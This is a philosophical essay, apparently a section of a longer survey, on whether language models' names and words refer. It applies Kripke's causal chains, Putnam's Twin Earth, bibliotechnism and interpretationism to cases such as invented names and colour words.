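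The reference claim concerns Paris, a city that people can photograph and visit, so it does not require access to things as they are in themselves. Søgaard uses Immanuel Kant's phrase for such things to describe strong reference, and one could object that strong reference is therefore an unreasonable demand, because if nobody can reach them, people have only weak reference too. A visitor may see Paris only through representations in the brain, but the city causes those representations, and no second representation has to match them first.

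Søgaard thinks that world models naturally fix what some words refer to, such as colour words, but that proper names depend more naturally on chains of communication between speakers. This division is plausible. Something may be orange partly because it looks like both red and yellow, so the position of orange among the colours helps settle what "orange" applies to. Ashby's identity doesn't depend on its neighbours in this way, since it would still be Ashby if they disappeared.

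A match can still be evidence of a connection between words and objects that it does not create. If a model's activations predict the coordinates of thousands of new places, by far the best explanation is the causal path that Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on, from places through people's writing to the model. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if those places had never influenced the training data. If such a path is what makes a name refer, the model's map is evidence of that path, and a model with a less accurate map might refer just as well.

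### Words that need no object

Coelho Mollo and Millière exempt logical words such as "and" and "not" from the demand for a connection with the world, because these words may have no meaning beyond their role in relation to other words.

Putnam's swap helps explain why these words are different. When "Ashby" comes to refer to Corby, "not" still makes true sentences false and false sentences true, whichever towns they are about. No rival set of objects fits the role of "not" equally well, because the role does not involve particular objects. Lewis remarks that Putnam seems to hold the logical words fixed without explaining why they are special or how they got their interpretation. If their role is all there is to them, that would explain both.

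The exception is narrow, and it may not include "every". The swap doesn't change what "every" covers in "Every town has a church", because it only rearranges the things that exist. But Putnam also considers interpretations that leave some things out, and these do change it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would object even to including "and", given their example of the AND gate.

If they are wrong, and a model that uses "not" correctly means *not* by it, that would support the meaning claim for a handful of words. But it wouldn't support the reference claim, because "not" doesn't name anything.

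## If reference is inherited from human speakers, does a world model matter?

A map that fits Ashby and its neighbours may fit four towns abroad just as well, so something other than the map has to connect the name "Ashby" with Ashby. Many philosophers think the name's history does this. People named the town and passed the name on to others, who wrote about the town. A model that learned from their writing may have acquired the connection along with the name. This is a form of *externalism about reference*, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker, such as history, environment and community. If it is right, a model's names might refer even with a poor internal map or none.

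### Referring with little or false information

Externalism arose in opposition to a theory that ties reference to information. According to that theory, roughly as Koch presents it in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), competent users of a name *N* associate it with a description *D*, and *N* refers to the one thing that *D* fits, or fits best. For example, "Barack Obama" would refer to Obama because what people know about him is true only of him. If this theory were correct, a language model's internal record of the world would matter a great deal, because *D* would have to come from that record.

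Saul Kripke argued in lectures in 1970 against the theory that a name refers to whoever fits the speaker's description. In the argument from ignorance, some people know only that Richard Feynman was a famous physicist. That description also fits Murray Gell-Mann, but they still refer to Feynman when they say "Feynman". In the argument from error, someone's only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb. This person's statement "Einstein invented the bomb" is false, because Einstein didn't. If the theory were right, it would be a true statement about somebody else.

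Kripke offered a different picture. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, other people meet him, and the name spreads from speaker to speaker. Someone far along this chain can refer to Feynman without remembering where they first heard of him. The chain begins when somebody fixes the referent, either by pointing to it or by describing it. Kripke thought each new speaker must then intend to use the name for the same person as the speaker they got it from. Someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark lacks that intention, so the aardvark's name isn't part of the chain.

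Defenders of the older theory can reply that everyone in the chain can accurately describe Feynman as "the person other people call Feynman". But this description picks out Feynman only because other people already use the name for him, so it relies on the chain.

Hilary Putnam argued for a similar view of words for kinds of thing with his story of Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid called "water" is not H₂O but another compound, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on both had the same beliefs about the liquid they called "water". Yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people had been using it for.

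Putnam also described a division of linguistic labour. Many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", the statement is false, so "beech" still refers to beeches when they use it. They rely on people who can tell the difference, such as botanists and foresters.

### Text with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) apply these arguments to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*. They imagine Luke, who first hears of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano from a one-sentence article that credits Peano with proving that arithmetic is incomplete. Kurt Gödel actually proved this. When Luke texts the claim to a friend, he says something false about Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it would not be about Peano, because no chain connects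 their trail to him.

A language model trained on the article might also write that Peano proved the theorem. Like Luke, it has had no contact with Peano. Sceptics argue that a model receives only form, and that form does not determine reference. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the model receives "forms with particular histories of referential use". Such a history can settle what a word refers to even if the user of the word knows nothing about that history. Luke wrongly thinks that his own use of "Peano" leads back to the person who proved the theorem.

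The remaining question is whether a model's use of a name continues the chain. Mandelkern and Linzen think this depends mainly on whether the model belongs to a speech community. As evidence that it does, they note that current models take part in conversations in fairly ordinary ways, but they stress that this is not decisive.

They also imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!", and most people would accept that he can refer to Peano too. The example is a good reply to anyone who thinks a speaker must have perceived something of the world outside, but it is weaker against the view that a speaker needs intentions, because Izzy is a human being who wants to get out.

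### Two pairs of networks

Suppose engineers on Earth and Twin Earth each train a network after removing every text about chemistry from the data. The remaining texts match word for word, and both networks start from the same random weights, so the trained networks are identical. A probe would find the same information in both, for example that water fills rivers and puts out fires, and every intervention would have the same effect.

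If the networks' words inherit their reference, "water" refers to H₂O in the Earth network's output and to XYZ in the other's. Suppose a comet of frozen H₂O passes both planets, and each network writes "The comet is made of frozen water". The first network's sentence is true and the second's is false.

Suppose one team trains two networks of different sizes and designs on the same library. One builds a detailed record of Shakespeare's life, plays and rivals, while the other learns so badly that it represents him as a painter. Both learned the name from texts about the same man, so on the externalist view both refer to him. When the second network writes "Shakespeare painted ceilings", it is wrong about Shakespeare, just as Luke is wrong about Peano.

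| Pair | Internal models | People who wrote the texts | What the word refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth and Twin Earth | Identical | Different communities | "Water" refers to different liquids |
| One library, two designs | Very different | The same | "Shakespeare" refers to the same man |

The first pair suggests that a world model is not enough to determine what a word refers to, and the second suggests that a good one is not necessary. If externalism is right, probes and interventions could therefore show a lot about what a network has learned about water or Shakespeare without showing what its words refer to.

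Søgaard's objection to treating identical networks differently is weaker here, because both networks refer and differ only in what they refer to. Externalists already accept that two people with the same beliefs can refer to different things, so they have no special reason to find this absurd for networks.

The first pair raises the question of which history determines reference. Suppose engineers install a copy of the Earth network on Twin Earth, where people ask it about the liquid in their taps. It learned the word "water" from texts about H₂O, but its users are talking about XYZ. Koch allows that a chatbot could take over a name from a user's message. The effect would last only for that conversation, because most chatbots are not trained on such messages. "Water" might then refer to different liquids in different conversations, even though the weights stay the same.

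### Does a chain need intentions?

Kripke's requirement about intentions is the main obstacle to applying his picture to language models. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think words have no literal meaning without certain intentions, and they deny that models can have those intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish a demanding version of the requirement from a modest one. On the demanding version, Luke must intend "Peano" to refer to whoever fits his beliefs about Peano. Luke's case refutes this, because Gödel fits those beliefs and Luke still refers to Peano. The modest version requires an implicit intention to use the name as one's community does, which a small child can have without being able to say anything sensible about reference. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model can have this intention.

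Koch assumes that models have no mental states and argues that the names they use refer anyway. He first asks when people need an intention to refer. Someone who has known Obama's name for years usually says it without thinking about matching other people's usage. So once a speaker has learned a name, it is enough that they do not decide to use it differently. Learning the name requires more, because something has to ensure that the speaker's later use continues other people's earlier use. In people, an intention to use the name as others do can ensure this.

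Kripke held that a speaker who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. He introduced this condition to rule out departures such as using "Napoleon" for an aardvark. Koch argues that a language model's design rules them out in another way. Pretraining builds a model to use words as its training texts do, so it will not start calling an aardvark "Napoleon" on its own. A user can tell a chatbot that Napoleon is an aardvark, but then the user has started a new chain of reference.

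*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that training does not connect a model with chains of communication at all, because training texts only supply data about which words follow which. It compares this to counting how often "and" appears in books by Kant and A. J. Ayer, where the count would be the same whether or not the two men were expressing thoughts. The paper relies partly on ChatGPT's own account of how it works, which is weak evidence because a chatbot may simply repeat what people have written about such systems. The comparison with counting is also imperfect, because counting yields only a number, whereas a language model produces names in new sentences like those in which people use them.

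Pepp, in *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025), drops the requirement for people as well as machines. As Millière and Buckner describe her account, a speaker can take over a name by mechanical repetition. She supports this with the way children use language and with cases of involuntary reference. A sleeper who mutters a friend's name might be such a case. She has to explain why the aardvark's owner does not refer to the emperor. A natural answer is that an intention can break a chain even though nobody needs one to continue it.

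Lederman and Mahowald don't require the model to have intentions either, nor do they require it to belong to a speech community. Their view, which they call *bibliotechnism*, is that language models are cultural technologies, like libraries and printing presses, that pass on what people have written. On this view, a model's words refer only *derivatively*, as the words on a photocopy do.

They test this idea on a crude model that picks single words at random from human texts and copies them. Each "Shakespeare" it prints refers to the poet. But if it happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the string is not a meaningful sentence, because the words came together only by luck. To produce meaningful sentences, a model must also respond to some broader feature of its data. Grammar is not enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical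 but makes no sense. They suggest that the feature is intelligibility. A language model trained on intelligible text produces intelligible text, and it would almost certainly produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

Under bibliotechnism, a world model could matter indirectly, because keeping track of who is where may help a network stay intelligible over a long story. But on this view, any other mechanism that kept the network intelligible would do just as well.

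### What history may leave out

In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) argues that a term's history does not generally ground its reference. He draws on philosophical work about contrastive explanation, which explains why one thing happened rather than another. For example, a letter's address explains why it went to Leeds rather than York, but not why it arrived at all, which also took a stamp and a postal service. Similarly, the history of "water" may explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than XYZ without explaining why it refers to anything.

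If this is right, the Twin Earth networks still show that an internal model cannot determine which liquid "water" refers to, but they do not show that either network's word refers. The argument from the two Shakespeare networks is also weaker. The further condition for reference may be an intention, which perhaps only a system with a certain internal organisation can have. The badly trained network might then fail to refer, even though its words have the same history as the other network's.

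*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* (2026) proposes that ChatGPT's designers supply the intentions that ChatGPT itself lacks. Its author shares an email account and the name Samuel with his son, and their bank sends both of them messages addressed to "SAMUEL". Each message refers to one of the two men, though nobody at the bank has either in mind. Likewise, a thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" displays a truth without intending anything. On this proposal, the names ChatGPT uses refer in a similar way, because its designers built it to give true answers.

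Lederman and Mahowald raise a problem for any account on which the meaning of a network's text depends on its creators' intentions. Suppose one team builds a network to measure how probable sentences are, and another team builds the same network as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second network could produce meaningful text.

Another problem with the proposal is that it treats a chatbot's names as much like detailed descriptions, which is how the chatbot tells the singer Tom Jones from the novel of that name. What the model has recorded would then help determine what its names refer to, so world models would matter. But Kripke's argument from error would also apply. If a model's only information about Peano were that he proved arithmetic incomplete, the proposal would imply that its word "Peano" refers to Gödel, and that its mistaken sentence "Peano proved arithmetic incomplete" is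 true.

In 2024, Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy replied to Mandelkern and Linzen from the opposite, *internalist* side. As Søgaard reports their view, they accept that causal histories may explain how some kinds of words refer, but not that they explain reference in general. They think models learn how expressions relate to one another but do not refer. One of their arguments is that people pass on words and names, but a tokenizer may split these into pieces, such as "appiness", that no speaker ever passed on and that have no history of referring to anything.

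This is a fair reason not to look for reference in single tokens, but it does not show that whole names don't refer. Lederman and Mahowald consider a model trained on letters. If it reliably printed real words, they would count those words as copies, because the model would be responding to the fact that the letters in its data formed words. Similarly, a photocopier copies names even though it reacts only to ink.

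Words such as "I" and "here" are harder for externalists to explain. The word "here" has the same history whoever says it, but the place it refers to depends on where the speaker is. If a chatbot writes "It is raining here", we can't tell from the history of English whether "here" means the data centre, the user's town or nowhere. In a story, "here" refers to where the speaking character is, so a model has to keep track of the scene to use the word correctly. Søgaard considers it an open question whether a model could learn the special role of such words from word statistics alone.

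### Is reference too easy?

Søgaard accepts that chains of communication matter but thinks that pure externalism is too permissive. If a causal connection with human text were enough for understanding, any network that trained on text for long enough would understand it, even one that had learned only that a capital letter often follows a full stop. He also describes two networks that both complete "Benny slams the" with "door". One relies on the connection between slamming and doors, the other on a chance connection between Benny and doors. The first seems to understand better, even though both have the same causal connection with the text.

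Separating the reference claim from the situation claim answers most of this objection. Externalists can agree that the first network understands more about doors and still hold that "door" refers to doors in both networks' output. Luke refers to Peano while understanding almost nothing about him. Lederman and Mahowald explicitly deny that a system must understand language to produce meaningful words. They can also at least deny that the network that knows only about capital letters produces sentences, because its output would be gibberish.

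In another of Søgaard's cases, two companies train copies of the same model, one not to be sexist and the other to be socialist, but the copies happen to end up identical. He asks whether the same output from the two would mean different things. Externalists can say that most words would mean the same thing in both, despite the companies' different aims. For example, both copies learned "door" from people who were writing about doors.

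Søgaard's *Initialisation Argument* starts from the random weights a network has before training. External factors such as the training text do not completely determine these weights, yet the weights affect the finished network, because training improves a network step by step from wherever it starts. Søgaard compares this to climbing the nearest mountain after being dropped somewhere in the Himalayas. He concludes that external factors do not completely determine the result of training, so a purely externalist account of language models must be incomplete.

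He considers two replies. The first is that an externalist could count the random number generator, and the seed an engineer typed into it, as part of the external history. This seems to save the theory in name only, since it is unclear what such a history would explain. The second is that networks with different starting points often end up with similarly structured representations, so the differences may not matter. But, as he points out, externalists would then be relying on evidence from inside the networks.

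A more direct reply is that externalism about reference is meant to explain what words refer to, not everything about the speaker. Chance can change people's beliefs too. Luke might have misremembered the article and believed that Peano was a composer, but his false belief would still have been about Peano. Similarly, training a network from a different random start might lead it to represent Shakespeare as a painter instead of a playwright, but the name would still refer to the same man.

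### One name, several chains

Chance inside the network matters more when several things share a name. Chains of communication link "Paris" to both the French capital and a town in Texas. If a model writes "Paris is lovely in spring", something has to select one of those chains.

Mandelkern and Linzen discuss the sentence "Kim won't eat the kiwi", which could be about a fruit or a bird. They think the surrounding text can often settle which one it is without any intention, and that a model's internal states can also help. In BERT, the vectors for an ambiguous word form separate clusters for its different senses. If the vector for "kiwi" lies in the bird cluster, the model should also give a higher probability to the names of other birds in the same position.

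*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* builds a broader proposal on such cases. It accepts that models inherit reference from human language, but argues that a causal chain leaves too much unexplained. The paper proposes that a name also has a *referential profile*, a structured set of descriptions, contrasts, inferences and corrections that lets speakers converge on the same thing. A model has to use the part of the profile that connects "Paris" with France when answering a question about capitals, but suppress it when the sentence is about Texas. The paper treats findings about internal features, such as those that respond to a particular bridge, as indirect evidence that models have a derivative kind of reference built on such profiles.

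Profiles are a good account of how a speaker uses a name well. They also come in degrees, since one model may confuse the two towns more often than another. But the Twin Earth networks have exactly the same profile for "water", so the profile cannot determine which liquid the word refers to. Luke's profile for "Peano" is extremely thin, but he still refers to Peano. The paper itself says that grounding comes from human practice. A profile can therefore help select one of several chains, but it does not replace them.

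An older version of externalism makes the information inside a speaker matter more. Gareth Evans noted that some names change their reference without anyone intending it. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, until Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and used it for the island. According to Koch, Evans's theory is that a name refers to the main causal source of the information that speakers associate with it. Nearly everything people now associate with "Madagascar" comes from the island, so the name refers to the island.

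To apply this theory to a language model, researchers would have to find out what information the model connects with a name and then trace where that information came from. Suppose a model has merged two politicians called John Smith into one. A probe could show what information it has attached to the name, and the training texts might show that most of it came from one of the two men. The information would not need to be true, because even false gossip about a politician comes from people's dealings with him.

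The tracing would be difficult. Søgaard cites an experiment that estimated how much individual training examples had influenced a network. When the researchers trained two networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 2–4%. This may not matter for Shakespeare, because all the likely sources lead to the same man, but it matters a great deal for John Smith, because many people share that name.

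### A name that nobody used before

A model can also introduce a name that has no earlier chain of use. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and state true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, took part in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. They take this to be the French revolutionary Robespierre. Presumably, nobody had called him Marion Starlight before.

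In their other example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and uses those names to describe it. Suppose it draws a ship, calls the taller mast Orrin and the shorter one Tamsin, and writes that Orrin carries two sails. No earlier text can explain why "Orrin" refers to the taller mast, because the mast did not exist until the model drew it. The model's causal contact with the mast is also unusually direct, since the mast consists of characters in the text the model is processing.

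Lederman and Mahowald ask whether human intentions could still give the model's new names their reference. Training on human feedback is unlikely to be the source, because they expect models without it to do the task almost as well. The difficulty about the two teams also applies to designers' intentions. The user may have intended the new names to refer, but a program that generates random prompts could produce the same request by chance, and the names would seem to refer just as well. They find an appeal to the reader most promising, but a reader could understand the same marks if the wind had blown them into the sand, even though they would then mean nothing.

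They think it is simpler to suppose that the model intends "Orrin" to name the taller mast. According to *interpretationism*, a theory of mind associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if they explain its behaviour well. Saying that someone wants coffee predicts what they will do far more simply than a description of their cells, whereas saying that an apple wants to reach the ground does not improve on gravity as an explanation. If an intention explains how a model uses "Orrin", including how it would answer further questions, interpretationists will count this as evidence that the model has that intention.

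Evidence from inside the model could show whether it keeps track of the mast. Researchers could look for a state that links "Orrin" with the taller mast, switch the link to the shorter one, and see whether the model writes that Orrin carries one sail. They could also edit the drawing so that Orrin becomes the shorter mast, and check whether the name stays with the same mast or moves to whichever is taller. The attention heads that Oh and Demberg found for swapped boxes suggest that models can connect labels with positions in a text, though those heads had nothing to do with introducing names.

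Such evidence might matter even more for Marion Starlight. One clue was that this person wrote a famous pamphlet defending the third estate, which arguably fits the Abbé Sieyès better than Robespierre. If a probe showed that the model already represented Marion Starlight as Robespierre when it first wrote the name, we would have good reason to call the pamphlet a mistake about him. If the model represented nobody in particular at that point and only added plausible details one at a time, the name may have had no definite referent at first, even though the finished text would be the same.

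A system can keep track of a named item without intending to refer to it. A drawing program can store the label "mast" with a group of lines and move the two together, and we can explain this without mentioning intentions. Interpretationists would answer that the program's few rules are enough to predict what it will do, but a language model's behaviour is much harder to predict from its weights. For them, the internal link is useful mainly because it suggests that the model will keep using the name consistently. Someone who thinks an intention requires a goal would want further evidence that the model chose the name to talk about the mast.

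The link fits better with another of Pepp's suggestions. According to Millière and Buckner, she thinks new names may rest on "basic reference", a capacity to have a particular object in mind without relying on language or full intentions. An internal state that tracks one mast through changes to the drawing and controls the use of the mast's name would be good evidence for something like this capacity. In this case, unlike with Shakespeare, the model's internal workings could be part of what makes the name refer.

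### Could structure fix the colours?

We can use the two networks trained on the same library to test Søgaard's hybrid view, on which a world model helps determine what colour words refer to. Suppose one network places "chartreuse" between yellow and green, where it belongs, and the other places it near pink. If each network's arrangement of colours determined what the word refers to, "chartreuse" would refer to a different colour in each.

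That is hard to accept, because some people also think that chartreuse is a kind of pink. When they call a pink dress chartreuse, they are wrong about its colour, rather than right in a private language. Their use of "chartreuse" resembles an ordinary speaker's use of "beech", in that other people's knowledge determines what the word refers to, despite their mistake.

The hybrid view can survive if structure helps to fix reference for the community rather than for each user separately. The relations among colours may help to explain how English speakers settled what "chartreuse" applies to, and each user, human or not, can then inherit that reference. The arrangement of colour words that Abdou and colleagues found in BERT would show how well BERT had learned those words, but it would not determine what they referred to.

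Reference may still require some minimum knowledge. Putnam thought that a competent speaker must know at least a stereotype, such as that beeches are trees. If a network treated "chartreuse" only as the name of a cheese, one could reasonably doubt that it was using the English colour word. As Mandelkern and Linzen point out, a language model should be able to learn the inferences this requires, since connections between words are what it learns best. Referring with words of this sort may require a small piece of a world model, but nothing close to an accurate map of the colours.

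A model could also show that it relies on other people's knowledge. According to Søgaard, Patrick Butlin requires a chatbot to stop counting something as an example of a concept once it learns that experts don't count it as one. Researchers could tell the second network that painters use "chartreuse" for a yellowish green, then check whether its internal state for the word moves away from pink and whether it stops calling the dress chartreuse.
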